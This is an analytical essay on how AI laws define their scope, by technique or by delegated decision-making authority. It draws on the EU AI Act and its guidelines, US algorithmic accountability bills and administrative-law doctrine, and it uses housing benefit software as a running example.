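# Defining the scope of AI oversight by delegated authority or by technique

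## What a scope rule does, and what it can turn on

The scope of a law on artificial intelligence (AI) is the range of systems, people and uses that the law covers. Legislators set this range in a scope rule, usually a short clause on what the law applies to and a list of definitions. Some scope rules are technique-based, which means they name a way of building software, such as machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data. Others are authority-based and apply according to how much power to decide or act people have given a machine, whatever its design. A rival approach is based on risk and either lists dangerous uses or sets a threshold of capability.

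A scope rule determines whether a law's duties apply. A statute may require a council to test its software for bias, tell residents that a machine assessed them and let them appeal to a human. If the software falls outside the scope rule, the council owes none of these duties. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. The choice between technique and authority concerns what the law regulates, which lawyers call material scope.

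The words that settle a law's material scope may appear in several places. Schuett separates the sentence "this regulation applies to AI" from the sentence that begins "AI means", and argues that legislators should use the first only if they have a good version of the second. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legislation, points to companion terms such as "deployer" (the organisation that puts a system to use) and "consequential decision". These terms often determine whom a law reaches.

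Trying to define the scope of oversight can use up a whole project. In 2017 New York's city council created a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the task force's definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that by the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had given up on the larger question of how the city used such systems and was only trying to decide which ones deserved oversight.

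### Proxies and their errors

Legislators want to cover the systems that are likely to hurt people. Nobody can tell which ones those are by looking at the software when an agency buys it, so the rule uses a proxy, something easier to observe that tends to go along with the danger. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought all rules work this way. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he gives the example of the minimum driving age. Legislators want responsible drivers and set the age at sixteen, though everyone knows that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds drive badly. On Schauer's account, the rule is a rule only because officials follow it even where it fits badly. An official who sets it aside whenever it gives the wrong result is deciding each case on its merits.

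A legislature could write a law that covered "any system likely to cause serious harm". Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one whose instructions are to "ensure safe driving". The legislature's law would resemble the second instruction, and companies would have to guess what it covered until somebody drew up a list of harmful uses, which would also be a proxy for serious harm.

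A proxy can be over-inclusive, covering systems that pose little risk, or under-inclusive, missing systems that pose a lot. Schuett ties each error to a legal principle: over-inclusion violates proportionality, which forbids the EU to regulate more than its aims require, and under-inclusion makes a law ineffective.

Suppose a country's public bodies run 100 software systems, 20 of which could do serious harm. A narrow scope rule covers 30 systems, including 12 of the dangerous ones, so it burdens 18 harmless systems and misses 8 dangerous ones. A broad rule covers 70, including 19 of the dangerous ones, so it burdens 51 harmless systems and misses 1 dangerous one. Moving from the narrow rule to the broad one burdens 33 more harmless systems and catches 7 more dangerous ones. The broad rule is better if missing a dangerous system is more than about five times as bad as burdening a harmless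 one (33 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.7). People who agree on every fact about the software can still disagree about that ratio. A rule that tracked danger more closely could reduce both kinds of error. If it covered only 30 systems but included 19 of the dangerous ones, it would burden 11 harmless systems and miss 1 dangerous one. Much of the argument over whether to define scope by technique or by delegated authority is about which comes closer to such a rule.

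The two errors also differ in how easy they are to repair. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while using it to turn away bears and pigs widens it, and widening seems to claim more power. Schauer adds that this impression depends on a view about which mistaken uses of official power are worse. By the same reasoning, a regulator can decline to pursue spreadsheets under an over-broad AI law, but will struggle to apply a narrow law to software that the legislature left out. Extending a law this way became harder in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Cavello and colleagues conclude that American legislators now have to get their definitions right in the statute itself.

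### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote. For example, it might award a set sum to a tenant whose income is below one figure and whose rent is above another. It does not learn from the claims it handles, and the same facts always produce the same answer. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses such a system for parental benefit. According to *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, a legal study of welfare administration in Europe, the software checks each condition in turn against a defined set of evidence, decides the claim and notifies the claimant. It settles about 65 to 71 per cent of cases with no official involved.

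A trained model gets its working rule from data. Developers supply past cases and their outcomes, an algorithm adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions match those outcomes reasonably well, and the finished model scores new cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has such a model, the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, for requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. In its public record of the model, the department classes it as supervised binary classification, meaning that it learned from examples labelled as one of two kinds. The model flags the requests with the highest risk of fraud so that staff can check them before the department pays any money.

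An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps with limited human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and which developers connect to tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. The agent takes a step, examines the result and chooses the next step. American law described something similar before today's agents existed. The first definition of AI enacted by Congress, which Cavello and colleagues reprint from a 2018 defence statute, includes an "intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning, reasoning, deciding and acting, among other means. Because the language model inside an agent is a trained model, a definition that names machine learning also covers agents.

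### Formal and real authority

Delegated authority is power to decide or act that a person or body has passed to a system. This can happen by statute or contract. It can also happen in practice, without any document, when the staff who are supposed to check a system's output stop checking.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. One of their examples is a thesis jury, whose members have the right to reject a thesis. But external members who take no interest until the document arrives usually have to accept it, because by then they have no time to form their own view.

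Their model shows why a sensible superior would behave like this. A subordinate looks into several possible projects and proposes one. The superior can always overrule him, but to do so wisely she must first spend effort learning what the projects are worth. Let *E* be the probability that she learns this and *e* the probability that he does. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because some of the alternatives are bad enough that choosing blindly is dangerous, and because the project he prefers is, on average, worth something to her. So the subordinate holds real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases.

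Suppose the superior is a benefits officer and the subordinate is software. If the officer has time to understand one claim in five, and the software produces a usable proposal for nine in ten, the software's proposal settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of claims, although the officer has the formal right to decide every one. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency, both common in benefits offices, among the things that shift real authority to subordinates.

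How much the superior loses by rubber-stamping depends on how far the subordinate's aims match her own. When the subordinate is software, that match depends on what its designers chose to have it look for. DWP's *Appendix A* (2021), a set of answers to questions from local councils, explains that the department built its risk model for housing benefit on reductions in entitlement and left out increases. Its reasons were that unreported reductions are, by its estimate, far larger and that modelling both would be very complicated. A council has to pay the right amount whether entitlement has risen or fallen, so an officer who simply followed the scores would pursue a narrower aim than the council's.

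### A claim for housing benefit

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent, and a single claim can serve as a test case for every kind of scope rule. A tenant applies and states her income and rent. The agency works out what she is entitled to, pays it, and from time to time checks whether her circumstances have changed. The agency can use many kinds of software in this process. The grid below sorts them by technique (rows) and by the authority the agency has given the system (columns).

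| | It recommends | It decides unless an official objects | It decides and starts or stops the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | Software calculates an award from the legal formula; an official approves or changes it | The calculated award takes effect after five days unless an official blocks it | The calculated award goes straight to payment |
| **Trained scoring model** | A high score marks the claim as probably wrong; an official looks into it and decides | A high score leads to refusal after five days unless an official blocks it | A high score stops the payment at once |
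| **Language-model agent** | The agent reads the tenant's papers and drafts a decision for an official | The agent's decision takes effect after five days unless an official blocks it | The agent gathers evidence, decides and instructs the payment system |

A technique-based definition selects rows of the grid. If it names machine learning, it covers the two lower rows, including a model that only suggests which files to open, but not the top row. An authority-based definition selects columns. If it names systems that decide without a person, it covers the right-hand column and excludes the left, while coverage of the middle column depends on how the law treats an official who could have objected but did not. The EU AI Act starts with technique, because its definition depends on whether software infers its outputs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data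 protection law, concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, so it starts with authority. A law scoped by risk that lists welfare benefits as a sensitive use covers all nine cells.

The choice matters in benefits administration because the systems with more authority have tended to use less advanced techniques. *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* treats two types of system as typical of the field: the rule-based system that decides alone (top right of the grid) and the learned system that assists an official (middle left). Norway's housing benefit system, running by the early 1970s, was the country's first fully automated routine, as Weitzenboeck (2021) notes in *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making*; by 2021 it decided most applications with no official involved. The Norwegian government has since proposed, in a bill of the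 2025–2026 session, to give those decisions an explicit basis in the housing benefit act. In Britain, DWP is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and it says that staff will make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Of these two systems, a law that named machine learning would cover only the British one, and a law that named decisions made without a human would cover only the Norwegian one.

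A system can fall into more than one cell. NAV, Norway's welfare agency, tells claimants that its software sometimes refuses an application by itself and sometimes passes the case to a case worker, so the same program may belong in two columns. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, automatically cancels or corrects its general housing allowance when the recipient has obtained a pension. Those cancellations belong in the right-hand column, regardless of what software is used or who handles the rest of the allowance.

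It can also be unclear which row a tool belongs in. DWP describes logistic and linear equations that estimate how likely a tenant's housing benefit is to fall, and by how much, from her age, gender, capital, type of tenancy and several other facts. Each month the department also scores every live claim and flags the 400,000 riskiest for councils to review. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that this tool uses neither AI nor machine learning. But logistic regression, which fits the weights of such an equation to past cases, is one of the first methods in a machine-learning textbook. If DWP's analysts fitted their equations that way, as the description suggests, a lawyer could argue that the tool belongs in either the top row or the middle one.

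Its column looks simpler because council staff examine each flagged claim and decide what to do, but a flag has consequences before they decide. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns tenants selected for review in 2026/27 that the council will suspend their claims if they do not complete the review within a month. Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* describes a case in which a council ended a tenant's award after she failed to send the papers it wanted, and she fell more than £20,000 behind with her rent. Her lawyers suspected, but did not show, that DWP's algorithm had prompted the review. The grid's columns record the formal position that an official decided. A law based on real authority would have to take into account how much time the official had for each claim and how often the official departed from what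 the software proposed.

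## The case for defining scope by technique

The case for defining scope by technique, regardless of how much authority is delegated, starts from the difficulty of inspecting a trained model. An official can check a hand-written program for housing benefit claims against the statute. With a trained model, she may have only millions of numerical weights to check, none of which anybody chose. Nobody can be sure how the model will treat a claim unlike the ones it learned from. If it keeps learning in use, the version running in September will differ somewhat from the one an auditor tested in March.

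The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act, contains a version of this argument. One of its recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) lists risks "inherent to AI systems": bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, openness to attack and lack of transparency. Duties written for those risks fit trained models best. Fixed-rule software, for instance, has no training data to examine for bias. Article 10 of the Act sets quality standards for training, validation and testing data, but for a high-risk system built without training, the standards apply only to the testing data.

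Defenders of technique-based definitions also point to scale. A case worker who misreads the rule on lodgers gets only her own files wrong, while a model with the same fault gets every lodger's claim wrong. This argument is weaker, because a hand-written program with one bad line does the same. But a programmer can find and correct that line, whereas the fault in a trained model may be spread across many weights and show up only in the pattern of its results.

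Defining scope by technique is also practical because it lets the law place duties on the developer, which the Act calls the provider, before the first sale. By then the provider can be identified and knows how it built the model. It does not know how much authority each buyer will give the model, since one council may use it to sort files and another may let it refuse claims. An inspector can check the provider's account of how it built the model against code and development records, without having to observe how often benefits officials overrule the software.

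Technique also determines who is competent to check a system. The Omnibus adds a list of technology codes for the outside bodies that test some high-risk systems. A body applying for this work must specify the types of system it will assess, using separate codes for categories such as expert systems, machine learning on images and video, and generative AI.

### From a list of techniques to one verb

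The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act was openly technique-based. It defined an AI system as software that its makers had developed with one or more of the techniques in Annex I and that could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by humans. Annex I had three groups. The first was machine learning, the second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and the third was statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The third group took in much of what an ordinary statistics office does. The Commission would have been able to update the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. (The final Act also has an Annex I, but that one lists product safety laws.)

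Legislators dropped the list during the negotiations and turned to the definition published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's 2019 definition named no techniques. The November 2023 revision described a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and Article 3(1) of the Act follows that revision closely.

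The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. Six of them exclude very little:

- The system must be machine-based, as all software is.
- It must operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control, so a program that takes typed inputs and produces an output by itself qualifies.
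- It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes also qualifies.
- It must have objectives, explicit or implicit. Implicit objectives include goals that arise from the training data without anybody stating them.
- Its outputs must be of a kind such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
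- Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, and a payment system is enough.

A housing benefit calculator that applies fixed rules satisfies all six elements. Autonomy is the element most like an authority-based test, but at this level it includes every column of the grid, even software that only recommends.

The remaining element of the definition is the verb "infers". Recital 12 of the Act explains inference partly as the capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data, and it contrasts AI with systems that automatically execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission takes the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the phase in which developers build the system. It accepts machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques capable of inference. These were the first two groups in the 2021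 list, and they have now returned through a recital. The Commission even includes "search and optimisation methods", formerly in the third group, among its examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

### Testing the line on small programs

The European Commission approved the content of these guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means. The Commission places four kinds of software outside the definition:

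- systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as a database query or an ordinary spreadsheet;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by a formula;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Suppose an official writes a small decision tree for housing benefit. If monthly income is below €1,200 and rent is above €500, the program awards €150, and otherwise it awards nothing. A person defined every rule, so the program is outside the Act.

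Now suppose the agency has lost its rulebook and gives a tree-learning algorithm 10,000 past awards, from which the algorithm recovers the same two thresholds and the same sum. The Commission names this method, supervised machine learning, as an AI technique, so the Act covers the second program. Its finished code may still match the first character for character, in which case an inspector would need the development records to tell them apart. The better reason for covering the second program is that no official ever approved the €1,200 threshold. The algorithm derived it from past decisions and would have copied any bias in them. Opacity is not a reason here, since anyone can read the program.

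A third version stores the rules as separate statements. Under one, a partner's income counts; under another, income above a limit reduces the award. A general-purpose engine chains them together to reach a conclusion about a tenant who lives with a partner. A lawyer could argue that this program is excluded because people wrote all the rules, or that it is included because the Commission lists expert systems and deductive engines among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques. Both arguments would be available even if this program and the first gave every tenant the same award.

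Linear regression is harder still. Suppose an agency wants to predict overpayments from the number of months since it last reviewed a claim, and has three past cases: €20 after one month, €30 after two and €70 after three. The standard method finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error. The average gap is two months and the average overpayment is €40. To find the slope, the method multiplies each case's deviation from one average by its deviation from the other, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the squared deviations in months, which gives 50 ÷ 2 = 25. The line starts at 40 − (25 × 2) = −10, so for a claim last reviewed four months ago, the program predicts an overpayment of −10 + (25 × 4) = €90.

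The program derived its model, including the 25 and the −10, from data, which is how Recital 12 describes inference. Yet the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in its first exclusion, the one for mathematical optimisation. Its sentence can mean that regression itself is outside the Act, or only that software for speeding up such methods is. The Commission reasons that these models do not go beyond "basic data processing", but a few paragraphs later it defines that category as involving no learning at any stage, and fitting a line to past cases is a simple kind of learning.

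The guidelines also give fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. A fraud model built with logistic regression therefore fits both an inclusion and an exclusion. The British tool that scores housing benefit claims with linear and logistic equations would too, if EU law applied to it. The uncertainty is partly deliberate, since the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and offers no exhaustive list. It still weakens the claim that technique is easy to check, because an inspector can take minutes to identify a program as a regression and still not know whether the Act covers it.

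### Listed uses and the exemption for minor influence

Meeting the definition in Article 3(1) creates few duties by itself. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III.

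Annex III adds scope by risk to scope by technique. It lists specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Point 5(a), for example, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

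Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk, so some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act altogether. Fixed-rule software that refuses housing benefit with no official involved is not assessed against the high-risk uses in Annex III, however serious the refusal.

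Authority matters only at the last step. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list, so a provider cannot avoid being covered by requiring a person to approve each result. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission interprets narrowly.

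The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that scans a tenant's papers, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify. It would not qualify if it also labelled some papers "useful" or gave the file a score, because labels and scores shape the official's assessment.

Under the second condition, the system improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. It might tidy the wording of a decision letter or point out a contradiction in it. The Commission distinguishes improving work from reviewing it, and treats a program that proposes a substantially different answer as doing more than improving. It also says the changes must not alter anyone's rights or economic position.

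The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them. A program could compare last month's completed eligibility checks with earlier practice and flag the unusual ones. It allows software more influence than the other conditions do, because an official may change a decision after seeing the flag. But the official must first properly review the case, including the original evidence, and the program may not propose outcomes on live cases.

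The fourth covers systems that do preparatory work for an assessment. Finding the legal provisions relevant to a type of claim could count, but recommending what to do with a particular claim does not, because the Commission treats a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role even when an official makes the final decision.

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act borrows the term "profiling" from the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations in a company's past hiring decisions. The tool might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.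 The exception applies broadly in benefits administration, since a model that estimates how likely a tenant is to have misreported her income is evaluating her reliability.

Article 6(3) resembles an authority-based definition because it depends on influence over a decision. When classifying a system, however, it measures that influence by the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, rather than by how often officials follow the output. The provider makes and records the assessment itself, and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can reject the assessment, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. An agency that turns an exempt document finder into a tool for deciding claims may also take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the intended purpose.

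On the housing benefit grid, Article 3(1) covers the six cells in the two lower rows and excludes the three in the top row. The boundary between these rows is blurred, because a scoring model that is only a regression may be excluded and a rule engine may be covered. A system's column does not affect whether Article 3(1) covers it. Article 6(3) is unlikely to exempt even the systems in the left-hand column, since the scoring model profiles tenants and the agent drafts a specific decision. The provider of the left-hand scoring model could make one other argument, that choosing claims for a closer look is not yet evaluating eligibility and so is not a use listed in point 5(a).

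### The changes of 2026

The Omnibus did not change Article 3(1), Article 6(3) or the uses in Annex III. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which affects the product route, so that software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also shortened the registration form for systems exempt under Article 6(3). Providers must still register and name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarize their grounds. They must keep the full assessment and give it to authorities on request. Outsiders will therefore learn less from the database about why a supplier thinks its benefits software is exempt.

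The main change was to the timetable. Legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission's lateness also helped speed the Omnibus through. Its guidelines on high-risk classification were due on 2 February 2026, but it issued a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The draft cannot alter the Act, but under it the Commission assesses AI components that together influence a decision as a single system, so a supplier cannot split a high-risk product into exempt pieces.

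The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The dates that now matter for scope are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition in Article 3(1) and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
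| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

A housing agency's software can therefore be an AI system today even though nobody yet owes the high-risk duties for it. Much of the technical detail is also missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

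### Objections and replies

Critics say technique-based definitions date quickly, and the 2021 list was vulnerable to this. The drafters responded by changing the wording to "infers", which can cover methods not yet invented if they derive a model from data. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the guidelines will also change as new uses and questions arise. This response works less well for old techniques, because the Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. If regulators followed that reasoning, a technique could fall outside the definition by becoming familiar, even if its effect on tenants stayed the same. The definition in the final Act is also harder to correct than the one in the proposal. The Commission can amend Annex III and the conditions in Article 6(3) by delegated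 act, but not the definition in Article 3(1).

A second worry is that an agency could avoid high-risk duties by replacing its neural network with a logistic regression, citing the guidelines and continuing to score the same tenants. Defenders can answer that the switch is still useful because outsiders can read a regression's weights and challenge them. They can add that a firm may have to give up a more accurate method to escape the Act. This reply largely succeeds if the legislature was concerned about opacity. It is weaker if the concern was that tenants lose money through biased or mistaken scores, because a regression fitted to the same records can reproduce the same bias, and the tenants have lost the Act's protections.

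The opposite complaint is that broad wording covers ordinary statistics. The Act's two-stage design gives defenders a good answer. In the earlier example of 100 public systems, the broad scope rule burdened 33 more harmless systems than the narrow one. Under the Act, any of those 33 without a listed use would drop out at Annex III with little burden on its owner, whereas no later stage can bring back a dangerous system that fails Article 3(1). It is therefore sensible to read "infers" broadly, and the Commission's exclusion of regression looks like a mistake by the technique camp's own reasoning. The same reasoning also raises a problem for the technique test itself. If Annex III mostly determines which systems are regulated, the main effect of Article 3(1) within the listed uses is to exclude fixed-rule systems, and its defenders have to show that those systems should be excluded.

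Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, think Article 3(1) defines AI by the wrong features. An octopus changes colour and shape but always has one head, three hearts and eight limbs, and they argue that a definition of AI should likewise rest on the parts that stay the same: the decision model, the data and the design of the interface. Within these they identify nine issues for regulators to watch. They think Article 3(1) establishes who has jurisdiction but does not show regulators what the problem consists of, and that the focus on high-risk uses leaves matters such as biased data in consumer products under-regulated.

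Tomić and Štimac's definition would still apply as techniques change, because a neural network and whatever replaces it will both have a decision model, data and an interface. But the hand-written decision tree has them too, since it applies a rule to a tenant's details and shows an official the result. Tomić and Štimac propose their definition as a working supplement to the legal one, and it suits that role because a regulator can use it to locate the parts of a system where things go wrong. As a scope rule on its own, it would cover all nine cells of the grid, so technique would no longer determine which systems are in scope.

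## The case for defining scope by delegated authority, and its roots in administrative law

Supporters of authority-based definitions want the law to cover fixed-rule systems too. Suppose a spreadsheet formula ends one tenant's housing benefit and a neural network ends another's. Both tenants lose the same amount, and both need to find out who made the decision and how to get it changed. On this view, the agency owes them the same answers and has to justify its use of either system, because in each case it gave a machine a power that an official used to exercise.

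### Definitions built around the decision

A simple system can do as much harm as a complex one, Winters argued in *What's in a name?* (2022), a survey of legal definitions for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. Winters accepts that a broad definition would put duties on organisations that use only simple tools, but thinks regulation would achieve little without one. Winters recommends a broad definition, with narrower categories inside it for systems that a legislature wants to treat differently, for example by banning them.

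One of the bills in the survey, Washington State's SB 5116, has this structure. It covers software designed to "automate, aid, or replace" a decision that affects residents' welfare or rights. It divides this software into "automated final decision systems", which make the decision without human intervention, and "automated support decision systems", which inform a person who then decides. The first category roughly matches the right-hand column of the housing benefit grid, and the second roughly matches the left-hand column. The middle column could fall into either category.

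Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, also argues against using technical terms in statutes. A definition that mentions "linear regression" or "neural networks" depends on judges, civil servants and the public all understanding those terms and applying them consistently. It also ties the law to the methods in use when it was written. Richardson thinks legislators who watch for future technology tend to overlook systems already in use. Her two case studies are systems for scoring teachers and police databases of gang members, both of which could escape scrutiny under existing definitions.

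She offers a comprehensive definition and a narrower one within it. The comprehensive definition covers any tool that uses computation to automate, analyse, aid, augment or replace government decisions or policy implementation, and lists 25 functions, including predicting and calculating. It is for laws that only require investigation, such as one that sets up a task force or orders an inventory. The narrow definition is for laws that impose bans, audits or other heavy duties, and covers systems that aid or replace government decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. Using both definitions, New York's task force could have begun with a broad inventory and postponed the choice of which systems to regulate.

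Even Richardson's narrow definition includes systems that "aid" a decision, so it covers all nine cells of the grid. She asks what part a system plays in a decision but accepts almost any part. The definition is narrower mainly because it requires certain effects, which brings it close to defining scope by risk.

In *Lineage Entries*, Winters, Cavello and Richardson trace similar wording through American bills. One, the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, covered a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" affecting consumers, and mentioned machine learning and statistics only as examples. Winters thinks companies could easily have avoided coverage by describing their processes as less automated than they were.

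The 2022 version covered any system, software or process using computation "the result of which serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Its drafters thought the earlier wording made software sound like a person. They also added a term for the whole procedure in which an organisation uses such a system to make an important decision, because automation can speed up a harmful procedure even when the software has no fault. Congress did not pass the bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. By then other federal bills and the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had drawn on its definition.

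Critics complained that the 2022 definition would cover a spreadsheet. Cavello answers that a spreadsheet is a consequential technology when somebody uses it to make consequential decisions. The drafters excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, if it does not influence the outcome. They used other terms to limit the bill further, to organisations above a certain size and to "critical decisions" about matters such as housing, employment and credit.

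That list of critical decisions serves much the same purpose as Annex III of the EU AI Act, so it excludes a spreadsheet that nobody uses for such a decision. But a fixed-rule program that refuses housing benefit meets the bill's definition and not the Act's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* instead recommends that state legislators avoid a single definition for every purpose and specify the systems that concern them. Richardson's pair of definitions partly follows that recommendation.

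### Borrowed power

A version of this argument existed in law before computers did. An official has only the power over a tenant's benefit that a statute grants. When the statute names who decides, that person cannot simply give the job to someone else, because the legislature chose who should hold the power and be held responsible for its misuse. When an agency gives the job to software, the question is whether the statute allowed it, just as it would be with a contractor.

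Taken literally, this principle would stop government from working, since no minister can personally read every claim. The British answer comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 Court of Appeal decision. The government had requisitioned a food company's factory during the war, and the company objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that a responsible official may decide in the minister's name, and that in law the decision is then the minister's own. He tied this to the minister's accountability to Parliament for the department, including for giving important work to someone too junior.

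Whether *Carltona* extends to a machine is uncertain. A minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk, which is a reason to extend it. But Lord Greene was describing officials who could bear responsibility and exercise judgement, and software cannot bear responsibility. Parliament has removed the doubt for many social security benefits through section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

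Local councils, which administer housing benefit, are in a different position because *Carltona* is about ministers and their departments. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to delegate its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, but it does not list software. Unless another statute authorised full automation, a council whose program refused claims by itself would have to argue that an officer had made the decisions using the program as a tool.

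### Germany's section 35a

Germany has turned the principle into a general rule for automated decisions. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public authority may issue an administrative decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

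Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are settled. If the law says that an agency "may" suspend a payment when a tenant fails to reply, the agency has discretion. A margin of judgement is room to apply a vague concept in a way the courts will not fully re-examine. If an agency has neither, its decision is "bound", meaning that the law allows only one correct answer, as when a tenant with a given income and rent is entitled to a fixed sum.

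The first condition lets the legislature, not the agency, choose which procedures to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report that a parliamentary committee gave this as one of four purposes for the section. Another was to warn against automating unsuitable decisions. The rule has had few uses so far. The main examples they give are broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration.

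The second condition can be hard to apply. Some concepts leave no margin of judgement, because a court can review their application in full, but a computer still cannot apply them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". Scholars have proposed reading section 35a to exclude decisions based on such concepts as well, but the legislative history does not support that. Automation may also be permissible where an agency formally has discretion but only one lawful option in the case at hand. Internal guidelines that commit an agency to using its discretion in a set way are a borderline case.

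The results below come from applying section 35a to the housing benefit grid, assuming that the award itself is bound and that no official opened the file in the middle-column cases.

| | It recommends | It decides unless an official objects | It decides and starts or stops the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | Permitted without special authority | Permitted if a law authorises it | Permitted if a law authorises it |
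| **Trained scoring model** | Permitted without special authority | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| **Language-model agent** | Permitted without special authority | Permitted on the wording, if a law authorises it | Permitted on the wording, if a law authorises it |

Section 35a does not mention technique, so the differences between the rows come from the decisions the systems make. A high risk score is not a legal ground for refusing a bound claim, so a refusal based on one would be wrong in substance even if a law authorised automation. Stopping a payment on suspicion usually involves discretion, which section 35a forbids a machine to exercise alone. The agent is harder to classify. If it reads the tenant's papers and applies a bound rule, it exercises no discretion, and courts can fully review its findings of fact. Some scholars think the section also requires the measure to be simple,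 which might exclude the agent, but the text contains no such condition.

In practice, German housing benefit falls under the separate code for social welfare procedure, which has a looser rule. Section 31a of that code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not require a separate authorising law or expressly exclude discretionary decisions. A high risk score would be an obvious reason to involve an official, so the scoring model would sort claims for staff, which puts it in the left-hand column. German tax offices already use software this way. A risk management system picks out unusual returns for manual checking, and the rest can go through automatically.

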